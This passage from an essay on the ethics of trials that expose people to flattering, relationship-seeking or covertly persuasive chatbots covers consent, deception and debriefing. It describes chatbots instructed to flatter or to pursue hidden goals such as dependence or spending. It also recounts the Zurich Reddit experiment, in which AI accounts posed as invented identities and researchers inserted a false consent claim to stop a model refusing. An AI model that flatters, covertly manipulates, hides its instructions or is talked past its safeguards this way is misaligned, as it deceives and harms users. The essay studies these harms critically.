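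David Wendler and Franklin Miller proposed a single standard, the net risks test. As Bernabe and colleagues describe it, an ethics board first has the researchers minimize every risk, then asks whether each part of the study offers participants enough potential benefit to make up for the remaining risk. Any risk left over is a net risk, which must be sufficiently low and justified by the social value of that part of the study. Finally, the board checks that the net risks aren't excessive in total. *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks* notes that ordinary medical care is stricter, because a treatment that poses any net risk is inappropriate there. Adding up the net risks matters most in long chatbot trials, because twenty conversations that each look harmless could together form a habit.

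"Sufficiently low" is vague, and the test gives no number. Bernabe and colleagues criticize both methods for conflating separate tasks, such as identifying what could go wrong, judging how much it matters, reducing the risk and making the final decision. A board reviewing a chatbot trial would do well to start with a written list of possible harms. Otherwise, a researcher whose survey measures loneliness might overlook the risk that a participant quits a job on the chatbot's advice.

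Miller and Brody defend a broader approach based on non-exploitation. They accept that research exposes a few people to risk for the benefit of others, but treat the rules against exploiting those people as constraints on the pursuit of knowledge. Valuable findings can't justify an otherwise unacceptable risk, and researchers may not impose even a minor risk if the question is trivial or the design is poor. A trial too small to detect the expected harm from a manipulative chatbot would therefore be unethical even if every conversation were short and every participant consented.

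*The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks* (Segal and Wendler, 2024) notes that research regulations around the world set no upper limit on risk for consenting adults, though most ethics committees consider some risks too high. Some commentators defend the committees' position by arguing that very dangerous studies could undermine public trust. Segal and Wendler point out that this reason applies only if the public finds out and reacts badly, so it doesn't explain why exposing people to very high risks is wrong in itself.

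### What infection trials can justify

Researchers already make people ill on purpose in some studies. Infection challenge trials expose healthy volunteers to a virus, bacterium or parasite, often to test a vaccine. In one kind of symptom-provoking psychiatric study, researchers lower the level of tryptophan, a substance the body uses to make serotonin, in people who have recovered from depression. Their symptoms return, typically for several hours and for no more than a day or two. Miller and Brody consider both kinds of study justifiable if the study has scientific merit, an IRB approves it, the researchers monitor participants carefully and participants give informed consent.

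Studies that deliberately infect volunteers show that researchers may sometimes cause harm on purpose. But the infections they use typically clear up on their own or respond fully to drugs. Ethicists disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The limits listed in *SARS-CoV-2 challenge studies* range from minimal risk to a 1 percent chance of death, and some writers want no limit for competent adults who consent to highly valuable research. One proposal rules out infections that are irreversible, incurable or possibly fatal.

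The rule against irreversible harm is probably the most useful of these limits for chatbot trials. If flattery makes someone one point surer of being right, the effect may fade and researchers can try to correct it, but nobody can reliably undo the harm if it persuades someone to leave a partner. Researchers can reduce this danger by asking about past decisions instead of pending ones, or by excluding topics that participants might act on right away. The three-week flattery trial deliberately included risky topics, so it needed stronger justification than the quarrel study.

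Chatbot trials also affect people who never agreed to take part. Researchers can isolate an infected volunteer to protect everyone else, but a participant whom a chatbot has talked out of apologizing after a quarrel goes home to the person they quarreled with. A board that considers only the risks to participants will miss the effects on these other people.

### The argument from the market

Researchers can use the fact that similar chatbots are on sale to defend the assignment itself, and not only to argue that the risk is minimal. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

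1. Millions of people already use chatbots that behave this way.
2. The chatbot in the harmful-exposure arm is no worse than those products.
3. The participants are adults who consent.
4. The knowledge is valuable, partly because so many people are exposed.

It is supposed to follow that researchers may assign people to the chatbot.

There is better evidence that people already encounter flattery from chatbots than that they already use them for companionship. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, without any special instructions, on questions with two possible answers. On one set, it chose the answer that matched the user's stated view 72 percent of the time, where 50 percent would be neutral. In the survey before their month-long trial, Kirk and colleagues found that 33 percent of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction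 or emotional support in the past year, but only 4 percent did so daily. The trial therefore introduced a new habit for most of the people assigned to discuss their emotional lives every weekday.

Researchers can test the claim that the chatbot is no worse than existing products. Kirk and colleagues, for example, scored 100 models on the same scale as the doses in their trial. The median model released in 2025 scored 0.28 (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.39). The two relationship-seeking arms were set at 0.5 and 1.0, so both were above the typical product.

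In the team's tests, each full unit on this scale added about 2.4 points to a ten-point rating of relationship-seeking. The 0.5 arm was therefore about half a point above the median 2025 model, and the 1.0 arm about 1.7 points above it. Some products scored above the median and may have matched the 0.5 arm. Kirk and colleagues found that ratings had risen by about one point a year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, the median model would have reached 0.5 in about six months and 1.0 in a little under two years. Researchers could therefore defend these arms differently, by arguing that they should learn about a likely product before millions of people use it. But this defense relies on a forecast, and researchers who use it can no longer claim that participants face nothing new.

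A stronger dose of a behavior isn't always more harmful. Attachment to the chatbot peaked at a dose of 0.5, so the arm least like commercial chatbots did not produce the most attachment. The ethics committee couldn't have known this in advance. The amount of use also matters, and participants talked to the chatbot far less than heavy users of commercial products do.

Instructing a chatbot to flatter can make it differ from commercial chatbots much more than a team might expect. Naveed and Fain had a simulated user repeatedly press models for a wrong answer. By the end, the ordinary model still gave the right answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for a version instructed to agree and validate. Before a team argues that its chatbot is like those already on the market, it should compare its chatbot with commercial ones, as Cheng and colleagues did.

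Agreeing to join a trial is different from choosing to use a commercial companion, so consent is a weaker justification here than it may seem. Participants agree to be assigned at random, sometimes without knowing what the options are. The value of the findings also depends on the trial's design, since regulators learn less when every arm has a chatbot.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Millions of adults already smoke, and a trial could use an ordinary brand of cigarettes, recruit adults who consent, and produce more reliable results than a survey. But no ethics board would let researchers assign nonsmokers to smoke a pack a day for ten years. The argument also needs the premise that the risk is low, and the number of people who already take a risk can't establish that. Widespread use would be reassuring if someone had counted the harms among users, but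 researchers are still trying to do that for chatbots.

Market exposure does help justify assignment in the narrower case of people who already talk to a flattering chatbot every day, since being assigned to a similar one adds little risk. This supports recruiting existing users and keeping the chatbot close to what they already use, but not assigning a companion chatbot to someone who has avoided them, especially since the relationship-seeking versions in the UK trial left people more inclined to seek AI companionship afterwards.

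A single chat about a minor past conflict is easy to justify because the risk is low, regardless of how many people already take that risk outside the study. Assigning people to spend a month with a chatbot that shows the suspected harmful behavior much more strongly than commercial products do needs a separate justification. Researchers need to monitor participants closely, have a question that a milder version of the chatbot couldn't answer, and have evidence from shorter trials that serious harm is unlikely.

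### Compared with what

Whether the flattering arm counts as harmful depends on what participants would otherwise have done. Tappin describes an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes talking to an early GPT model, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. The chatbot and the stranger reduced loneliness by about the same amount, while the other two activities did not reduce it. A chatbot can therefore look helpful compared with time spent alone but no more helpful than a conversation with another person.

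The choice of comparison affects both the ethics of the trial and the meaning of its results. People assigned to a flattering chatbot may end up worse off than those assigned to a neutral one, yet no worse off than if they had never joined the trial. Equipoise concerns the difference between the arms, but a participant deciding whether to join has more reason to care about how joining would affect them. Even a flattering chatbot could benefit someone who would otherwise get no help with a problem, but it could leave someone who would have called a sensible friend worse off.

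In the UK trial, whether emotional conversations appeared harmful depended on the comparison group. People who discussed their emotional lives did slightly worse than people who discussed policy. But Kirk and colleagues found no difference between the emotional group and the single-session group, while the policy group did better than the single-session group. This suggests that the emotional conversations didn't damage participants' health on average, and that participants may only have missed a benefit. This explanation is tentative because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one session or a month of conversations.

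The comparison arm can also carry risks. Among participants who chose to say goodbye to the coldest chatbot, 16 percent felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 percent for the other versions. Leaving people without a chatbot can carry risks too. Tappin notes that a trial of a therapy chatbot compared it with a waiting list, and that being on a waiting list may itself worsen symptoms. An ethics board should therefore review every arm, including the control.

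Tappin argues that studies of chatbots' effects on society should compare chatbots with whatever they replace. Nobody has good data yet on what they replace, and the answer may change as more people use chatbots, since the friends people would otherwise have called may be talking to chatbots themselves. Until better data exist, a trial with both a neutral-chatbot group and a no-chatbot group will be easier to interpret than a trial with only one of them. It will also be easier to justify, because under Freedman's second condition a trial should be able to settle a dispute.

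### Whether a safer design could answer the question

Assigning people to a chatbot suspected of harm is hard to defend if a safer study could produce the same knowledge. One option is to have existing users stop using AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 US adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent during the ban.

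Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. The 14-day group also saw more people in person and felt more supported. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among those who answered a follow-up survey. Zhao and colleagues found no effect on mood or broader well-being, and no significant change in working hours. Some participants said they asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI.

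This design compares using a chatbot with not using one, which most of the exposure trials didn't do, and nobody has to use a chatbot that is worse than usual. But it removes every feature of AI at once, so it can't show whether flattery, friendliness or convenience was responsible. Convenience is a plausible explanation because 84 percent of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only about 3 percent of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

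The results also call for caution because participants knew whether they had given up AI, which may have influenced their answers. In the 14-day group, 86 percent answered the final survey, compared with only 74 percent in the one-day group, perhaps because the longer ban earned a bonus of $80 and the shorter one $5.71. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the uneven dropout and got similar results, but no adjustment can rule out bias from people who left. They also recruited only people who would stop using AI for $40 a week. Someone deeply attached to a chatbot might refuse that offer or find the separation distressing, so removing AI isn't necessarily safe for the users of most concern.

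Researchers can also make the chatbot less flattering than usual. Ordinary models already flatter people, so a trial that compares an ordinary version with a more candid one exposes nobody to more flattery than they would get outside the trial. The disadvantage is that these two versions differ less than a candid version and an especially flattering one. In one of Naveed and Fain's tests, a version with instructions to be objective agreed with users 55 percent of the time, the ordinary version 72 percent and the most flattering version 89.5 percent. The gap between the objective and ordinary versions was about half the gap between the objective and most flattering ones. If the effect on people shrinks in proportion, which nobody has shown, the safer trial would need about four times as many participants. This would be expensive, but the extra participants would face little extra risk.

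Researchers can also restrict the conversation to harmless topics. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss social media moderation, a four-day workweek and a ban on single-use plastics, and another 198 get feedback on emails they had written. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the chatbot and blocked other topics to prevent the flattering versions from having a harmful influence. The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of the final emails. But people who talked to the objective version lost confidence more often, in 14 percent of discussions compared with 4 percent for the ordinary version.

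Each study had only about 50 people per version, so it could easily have missed moderate effects. The choice of topics is a more basic limit, because a person can change their mind about plastics without losing anything, and a reassuring result on that subject is weak evidence about flattery during a divorce. Starting with harmless topics is sensible, and if flattery has a large effect even there, researchers may not need to test riskier ones.

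Researchers can avoid exposing anyone by testing chatbots on simulated users. In *Stress Testing Chatbots to Make Them Safe*, an interview by Frances (2026), the software researcher Monperrus and the engineer Stenqvist propose using AI to simulate patients with psychosis, suicidal thoughts, eating disorders or social isolation. The tests would run for up to 100 exchanges, because a chatbot that responds well at first may gradually give in as the patient insists. Monperrus and Stenqvist acknowledge that clinicians have not yet validated the method. *SimAI* (2026) describes simulated patients based on published psychiatric case reports. It acknowledges that the simulations may not capture the variety of real patients and that any safety findings depend on how realistic the simulations are.

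Simulation is a good way to find out what a chatbot does. If the chatbot encourages a simulated patient's delusions, its developers should fix it without waiting for a trial on people. But a simulated patient can't show whether real people would believe the chatbot, act on its advice or see less of their friends a month later. Researchers run field trials to measure those effects. They can make a trial safer by using simulation to discard dangerous versions before any participant uses them.

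Another alternative is to study people whom chatbots may already have harmed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes Moore and colleagues' analysis of chat logs from users who had suffered psychological harm. Flattering messages were common in those logs. Such logs can reveal severe cases that no ethical trial would create, but they can't establish that flattery caused the harm, because flattering messages are also common in unharmed users' conversations.

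These designs narrow the cases in which researchers need a harmful-exposure arm, but none fully replaces one when the question is whether a particular behavior causes a particular harm. Researchers should try taking AI away to learn whether using it makes people lonelier, and should start with simulations to learn whether a chatbot gives in to suicidal users. In trials with teenagers, taking AI away or making it less flattering is much easier to defend than increasing a suspected hazard.

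### When there is enough evidence

Uncertainty is part of what justifies exposing people to potential harm in a trial, so each informative result weakens the case for another trial. According to Freedman, clinical equipoise ends when no open-minded clinician who knew the results would still favor the losing treatment. Few experts favored the flattering chatbot to begin with, so a better test here is whether a reasonable person who has seen the existing evidence could still doubt that the harm is real or large enough to matter, and whether another trial would change what companies, regulators or users should do.

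By that standard, the case for some experiments is weak. Cheng and colleagues have already compared flattering with critical replies in three experiments, so repeating that comparison with similar participants would expose people to flattery for little gain. The case is stronger for replicating Ibrahim and colleagues' exploratory finding about satisfaction with social life, because the result could change what a careful reader believes.

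A result for a 2025 model may not hold for its successor, so researchers have a reason to test the new product as it is, but they have less reason to build an exaggerated version of it. The severity of the harm also matters. If credible evidence linked a behavior to suicide, researchers shouldn't assign people to that behavior to measure the rate more precisely, even if the evidence fell short of the usual statistical standard. Freedman similarly worried about continuing a trial out of "blind fealty to an arbitrary statistical bench mark".

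Companies have an incentive to keep asking for more proof, since a behavior that harms users may also keep them coming back. If researchers always responded with another trial that exposed people to the behavior, they would put more participants at risk. Once a harm is reasonably clear, researchers can instead test remedies by randomly assigning some users to a chatbot with less of the behavior and leaving the others with the ordinary product. Such a trial can still measure how much the behavior matters, and researchers expect the users given the modified chatbot to do better.

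## Consent, deception and debriefing

If researchers tell participants that a chatbot will flatter them, some will discount what it says, and others will guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. But participants who aren't told about the flattery can't consent to the risk that the trial is meant to study. Researchers usually compromise by telling participants only part of what the trial involves.

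### How much to tell people beforehand

Take a trial that compares a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. The researchers could handle consent in any of these ways:

| Arrangement | What they might say before the trial |
|---|---|
| Full disclosure | "We suspect that flattery from chatbots is harmful. Chance will decide whether you get a flattering chatbot or a neutral one." |
| Incomplete disclosure | "You will discuss a personal conflict with a chatbot. We will explain more at the end." |
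| Authorized deception | "We will mislead you about the purpose of this study. Please take part only if you accept that." |
| No consent | Nothing. People don't know that there is a study. |

Researchers can fully disclose what each arm of a trial involves without telling participants which one they are in. In drug trials, patients are routinely told that they may get a placebo, but not whether they did. This works less well in chatbot trials, because people who know that a chatbot might flatter them may recognize the flattery.

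With incomplete disclosure, the consent form is accurate but omits something important. The Belmont Report accepts this only if the research truly needs the omission, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and the researchers have an adequate plan for debriefing. It also says that researchers should never hide risks to win people's cooperation and should answer direct questions truthfully.

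Authorized deception gives people more choice than deception without warning, because anyone who minds being misled can decline to take part. But the people who do take part are wary, and they may mind deception less than most people do.

Researchers sometimes stretch the term "authorized deception." In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask a chatbot for everyday advice. For some of them, the chatbot had a hidden goal, such as making the user more dependent on AI or more willing to spend money. The researchers say they treated this as authorized deception. In the consent form, they warned of "mild persuasive language" and explained that they would describe some details only at the end, to keep the results valid. That is closer to incomplete disclosure, because someone could sign the form and still reasonably assume that the chatbot was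 trying to help.

### When US rules allow concealment

Under the Common Rule, an IRB may waive consent, or let researchers leave out or change parts of it, only if it finds that:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk;
- the researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver or change;
- if they use identifiable private information or biological samples, they could not practicably do the research without the identifying details;
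- the waiver or change will not harm participants' rights and welfare;
- the researchers will give participants further relevant information afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.

An IRB can let researchers withhold information from participants when seeking consent only if the study poses no more than minimal risk. If a team wants to expose people to a month of manipulation by a chatbot and its IRB judges the risk to be more than minimal, the consent form has to describe the foreseeable risks, even if that puts participants on their guard.

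Read literally, the rule also makes it easier for an IRB to waive consent altogether than to approve a consent form that withholds only the fact that a chatbot had instructions to manipulate participants. An IRB that alters consent instead of waiving it must still make sure people get the information a reasonable person would want before deciding, and most people would presumably want to know about those instructions.

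Whether a study qualifies for a consent waiver depends largely on the word "practicably". A study has a weak case if full consent would only raise its costs or slow recruitment. Researchers can usually make the better argument that full disclosure would destroy the effect they want to measure. An IRB should ask for evidence of this, and a trial from June 2026 provides some.

### Whether a warning spoils the result

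Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, recruited 2,800 people and analyzed answers from 2,610. Everyone talked to a flattering chatbot, like the one in the quarrel study, about a real conflict. Only the banner above the chat differed between groups. One group saw no banner, another saw a notice that the chatbot was AI, and a third saw that notice plus a warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth group saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

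The plain AI notice had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations depending on the kind of trust. They also made people see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again, but did not reliably make them less sure that they had been right or more willing to make amends.

The trial can't show that warnings have no effect on judgment. The team decided in advance that the smallest effect worth caring about was 0.15 standard deviations. It measured two outcomes for each of the two explicit warnings, and only one of those four comparisons was precise enough to rule out a benefit of that size.

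If people are swayed almost as much after reading a warning that a chatbot may validate them when they are wrong, researchers can put a similar sentence on the consent form and still measure how flattery affects judgment. The finding is therefore fairly good news for research ethics, though discouraging for legislators who have considered warning labels as a way to protect users. A team studying trust in the chatbot has a better case for concealment, because the warnings did change trust.

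The Belmont Report says that direct questions about the research should always get truthful answers, but the chatbot in this trial was also told not to disclose its instructions. A participant who wonders whether it is just taking their side will probably ask the chatbot, not the researchers, and may not get an honest answer. The consent form could at least tell people to put such questions to the research team.

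### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran a persuasion experiment on users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView without their knowledge. On the forum, which has almost four million members, users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a symbol called a delta to any comment that changes their mind.

The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* describes the method. The team randomly assigned each suitable new post to receive one of three kinds of AI comment. Generic comments drew only on the post itself. For personalized comments, a separate language model first read up to 100 of the user's earlier posts and comments and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. For all three kinds, the system drafted 16 replies,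 picked one through a knockout tournament, and posted it after a delay, typically of about 15 minutes. The researchers said they had created 13 accounts, according to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* put the number of comments at 1,783.

Some of the accounts used invented identities. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* lists a rape victim, a trauma counselor specializing in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content before it went up, so at least one person saw and approved these false identities.

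404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the researchers also made a false claim in their prompt for the profiling model. They wrote that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", and told the model not to worry about ethics or privacy. No user had consented. The researchers presumably added the claim to stop the model from refusing. If so, they used it to get past a safeguard meant to protect people who hadn't consented.

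Generic comments won deltas 17 percent of the time, personalized comments 18 percent, and the third kind 9 percent, compared with 3 percent for human comments. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, partly because the team randomized posts among the three kinds of AI comment but not between AI and human comments. The team also dropped every post that was later deleted and analyzed only 478 of the 1,061 posts on which the AI accounts commented.

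A faculty ethics committee had reviewed the plan for the study. The study was one of four in a project on using AI to reduce political polarization (The Washington Post, 2025). According to a university spokesperson quoted by 404 Media, the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers informed nobody beforehand and broke the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. They could do this because the committee's assessments are only recommendations, unlike an American IRB's decisions on covered research. The researchers nevertheless wrote in their draft paper that the university's ethics committee had approved the study.

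The forum's moderators told members about the experiment in late April 2025. They complained to the university and asked it to block publication. According to the moderators, the university first replied that the lead researcher had received a formal warning. It also said that the project yielded important insights, that risks such as trauma were minimal, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

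Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands. Within days the researchers decided not to publish. The university announced a detailed investigation, and the committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before researchers experiment on them.

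The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the topic was important enough to justify it, that they had checked every comment, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. A moderator replied that the forum is happy to help researchers who ask first and has often done so. The moderators objected that this team hadn't asked and was manipulating members instead of observing them. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone. According to The Decoder, they also feared that publication would encourage imitators.

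The moderators have the stronger argument. The feasibility defense explains why the team didn't tell individual users, but not why it couldn't ask the moderators. They might have refused, but that is no excuse for not asking. The defense also doesn't justify the invented rape victim, since the team could have tested AI arguments without inventing anyone's experience.

Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) is an interview with Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva who sits on Switzerland's national ethics commission. Her conditions for research without consent resemble the American ones. The risk must be low, the question must be unanswerable by any other method, and the knowledge must be valuable enough to justify the study. As soon as possible afterwards, researchers must tell people what happened and why, and let them withdraw their data. She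 adds a condition the American list lacks, which is that researchers working inside a community need permission from whoever looks after it, as they would from a school's administration.

Hurst thinks that the AI's posing as a trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category, but she admits that, as a committee member, she might not have foreseen it. An ethics board can't read a language model's messages before approving a study, as it can with a questionnaire. A board that waives consent for a chatbot study should therefore limit what the chatbot may claim and have someone enforce those limits during the study.

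### Covert persuasion with consent

More recent work has weakened the claim that covert persuasion cannot be studied with consent. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters to use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 1,422 of the 3,160 participants to a version with secret instructions to add a sentence or two against the participant's view of universal basic income whenever a conversation touched on jobs, money or a similar subject. All participants had agreed at the outset to join a study in which they might encounter persuasive information.

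Over eight weeks, the secret instructions moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have been more resistant because they knew they were in a study. Their trial also can't fully replace the Zurich one, since people on Reddit thought they were arguing with other people. Still, the researchers got a usable answer about covert influence from people who had agreed to be studied.

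The trial's consent procedure was far better than none, but it wasn't authorized deception, because a warning about persuasive information doesn't tell people that the assistant they use every day may be arguing against their opinions. The IRBs at Yale and Columbia judged the trial exempt, but the ethics statement doesn't name the exemption category. If it was the one for benign behavioral interventions, the decision is hard to reconcile with the single-day limit that the HHS advisory committee proposed. The ethics statement doesn't mention a debriefing either. The shift in opinion was tiny, but people who had spent eight weeks with a chatbot arguing against them deserved to be told about it.

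### What a debriefing has to undo

A debriefing should correct any false belief that the trial produced and relieve any distress, including distress at learning of the deception. These aims can conflict, because the more plainly researchers explain a deception, the more foolish a participant may feel.

In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults chatted for a month with a companion chatbot called Day without knowing that it had a strategy for each conversation. In interviews afterwards, the researchers revealed those strategies and the profiles Day had built of its users. Some participants felt empowered, while others felt disenchanted. The study is too small to show how common each reaction is, but the mixed reactions are a good reason to have a person present at the debriefing who can respond to participants.

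Debriefing may not fully correct a false belief. In *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975), participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received scores that had nothing to do with their answers. The researchers then told them that the scores had been fixed in advance, but participants who had received high scores still rated their own ability higher than those who had received low scores did. This is probably because people think up explanations for a result, such as being a good judge of character, and still believe those explanations after they learn that the result was false.

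Ross, Lepper and Hubbard also tried a fuller debriefing, in which they described this tendency and how it might be affecting the participant. This debriefing generally removed the false beliefs participants had formed about themselves.

Flattery from a chatbot may be especially hard to undo through debriefing, because the chatbot also gives the user reasons to believe it. For example, it might tell him that he was protecting his boundaries, or that his friend had ignored his feelings for years. When a researcher later reveals that the chatbot was instructed to agree with him, he still has those reasons, and some of them may be true.

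A recent test of debriefing had more encouraging results. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it. In the first experiment the chatbot had no safeguards, and when it argued in favor, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told these participants that the chatbot had misled them and used a second AI conversation to rebut each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending nearly 6 points below its starting level. With an ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief rose by about 12 points and, after the debriefing, ended about 3 points below its starting level.

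One participant's confidence that the government uses chemtrails to control people's behavior rose from 49 out of 100 to 99 after the conversation with the chatbot, then fell to 10 after the correction in the debriefing. Without the debriefing, the participant would have left the study almost certain of a false claim that the researchers' own chatbot had promoted.

Costello and colleagues measured belief immediately after the correction, when people knew which answer the researchers considered right, so the improvement may partly reflect politeness and may have faded later. The chatbot had also raised belief in conspiracy theories it never mentioned, and rebutting specific claims may not undo that increase.

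A conspiracy theory is also easier to correct than flattery, because it rests on checkable factual claims. If a chatbot has told a woman that she was right to stop speaking to her mother, the researchers can't rebut it, because they don't know whether she was right. They can only tell her that the chatbot's approval isn't evidence either way. This makes flattery more like the false scores in the 1975 study than the chemtrails theory, so researchers should use the fuller debriefing that worked in that study.

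The warning-label trial gives a further reason for doubt, because people warned that the chatbot might wrongly validate them trusted it less, but it influenced them almost as much. A debriefing could also leave someone distrusting the chatbot while still holding the opinion it had encouraged. But the trial did not test debriefing. Its labels came before the conversation and said only that the chatbot "may" agree too readily. In a debriefing, researchers can tell participants that the chatbot was in fact instructed to agree, and participants have a particular conversation to reconsider. Ibrahim and colleagues gave everyone such an explanation at the end, but only after taking their measurements.

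Cheng and colleagues debriefed people in the quarrel study too. Nobody has reported whether people debriefed this way return to their earlier view of the conflict. To find out, a team already running a flattery trial would only need to repeat two or three of its questions after the debriefing and again a few weeks later. Until someone does this, an IRB should not treat a debriefing as proof that the effects of flattery are reversible.

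### Debriefing in practice

In a trial lasting weeks, a single explanation at the end leaves people misled for too long. Kirk and colleagues held weekly debriefings in their month-long trial, with educational material suited to the subject each person was discussing. The debriefings could not reveal the manipulation without ending it, but they gave people a source other than the chatbot to consult. After the trial, everyone went through a longer "off-boarding" procedure that explained the research's aims and offered resources on relationships between people and AI.

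Afterwards, 93 percent of participants agreed that they had enjoyed the study. That suggests few felt mistreated, but it doesn't show that the off-boarding corrected anything. The trial had left users of the friendlier chatbots somewhat more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious. In the debriefing, researchers shouldn't tell them that no AI could ever be conscious, because nobody has established that. They can explain that the team had turned up a setting that made the chatbot talk more about having feelings, so what it said is no evidence that it had any.

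In the debriefing for Shen and colleagues' hidden-incentives study, the researchers told each participant what hidden goal their chatbot had been pursuing and asked whether they thought that goal was morally wrong. They then explained the study's purpose and conditions, gave contact details for the team and the IRB, and answered questions. Participants could also withdraw their data. Participants need to know the particular goal so that they can tell which part of the advice to distrust. Someone who has heard that risky investments are generally worthwhile needs to learn that the chatbot was promoting spending, which they would not learn from a general statement that the study was about persuasion.

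This study also shows why researchers should check whether a debriefing worked. People whose chatbot had a harmful goal were about twice as likely as those whose chatbot had a benign goal to move toward the belief it was promoting. The researchers asked about beliefs before and after the conversation, but not after the debriefing, so they don't know how many people left still believing what the chatbot had told them.

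### A debriefing for someone who acted on the advice

Suppose a woman in a month-long trial gets the flattering chatbot. In the second week she tells it that her sister hasn't repaid a loan and that she is thinking of cutting off contact. The chatbot calls this a healthy boundary. That evening she writes to her sister that she doesn't want to hear from her again.

The researchers will learn how the AI has affected participants' actions only if they ask. A standard debriefing text at the end of a survey suits a trial that changes only opinions, but Luettgau and colleagues found that most people reported following a chatbot's personal advice. The team should ask participants every week whether a conversation has led them to do or decide anything. If a participant says yes, a trained staff member should call within a day or so, while any resulting quarrel is still fresh.

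The caller might say, "The chatbot you talked to had instructions to support whatever you did. If you had told it you were going to forgive your sister, it would have supported that too. So its approval doesn't tell you whether you were right, and we don't know either." Admitting this uncertainty matters because the sister may have been exploiting the participant for years, and a researcher who urged her to make up would also be giving uninformed advice.

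Ross, Lepper and Hubbard's results support the next step, in which the caller explains that people often keep the reasons a chatbot gave them even after they stop trusting it. They could look at the transcript together and separate what the participant had thought about her sister before the conversation from what she first read on the screen. If "healthy boundary" was the chatbot's phrase, she can decide whether she would have used it herself.

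If she then regrets the message, the team should help her with the consequences. It could write a short letter confirming that she was in a study whose chatbot was instructed to endorse her decisions, and she could decide whether to show it to her sister. The researchers shouldn't contact the sister, because that would expose the participant's private conversations. They should offer the participant a session with a counselor from outside the project, at the study's expense, and call her again after a few weeks.

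Once a participant knows what the chatbot was doing, her part in the experiment has to end. The team loses her data, and losing many participants this way may bias the result. The team should plan for this by recruiting more people or choosing less dangerous topics, and should not delay telling participants in order to protect the sample.

### When access ends

Some participants will miss the chatbot. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the people who chose to say goodbye had rated their sadness about the conversations ending at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 36 for those who left without a goodbye. The researchers had set out to produce attachment in some of these people, so they can't treat the sadness as a private matter unrelated to the study.

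At a minimum, people should know the trial's end date before they agree to take part, and should get a reminder a week or two before it. Saying goodbye to the chatbot should be optional. The consent form for a companion trial should also include the risk that participants will miss the chatbot, because someone who has recently lost a partner might sensibly decide not to go through another separation.

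It is harder to say whether researchers owe participants continued access to the chatbot. After a drug trial, there is a good case for letting patients keep taking a drug that helped them. The case is weaker for a chatbot that the researchers suspect creates dependence, and in this trial four weeks of the friendlier versions had no measurable health benefit. Leaving the chatbot running would prolong the exposure without anyone monitoring it. Sending participants to a commercial companion would be worse, especially because the trial had already made them more interested in finding one.

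A team with a steering vector could gradually reduce the chatbot's friendliness over the last week of a trial, much as doctors often taper a drug when stopping it suddenly would cause withdrawal. Nobody has tested this, and it could backfire. People who said goodbye to the coldest version were the most likely to feel worse afterwards, and participants may find a gradual loss of warmth more painful than a goodbye on an agreed date. Shorter and less frequent conversations with an unchanged chatbot might be a kinder way to taper.

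Participants also leave a record of what they confided to the chatbot. Across all versions of the trial, they rated their comfort sharing personal thoughts with it at an average of 68 out of 100. At the end, researchers should tell participants who can read those conversations and how long the team will keep them, and give them a chance to delete the record. Some may want a copy of what they wrote, and there seems to be little reason to refuse.

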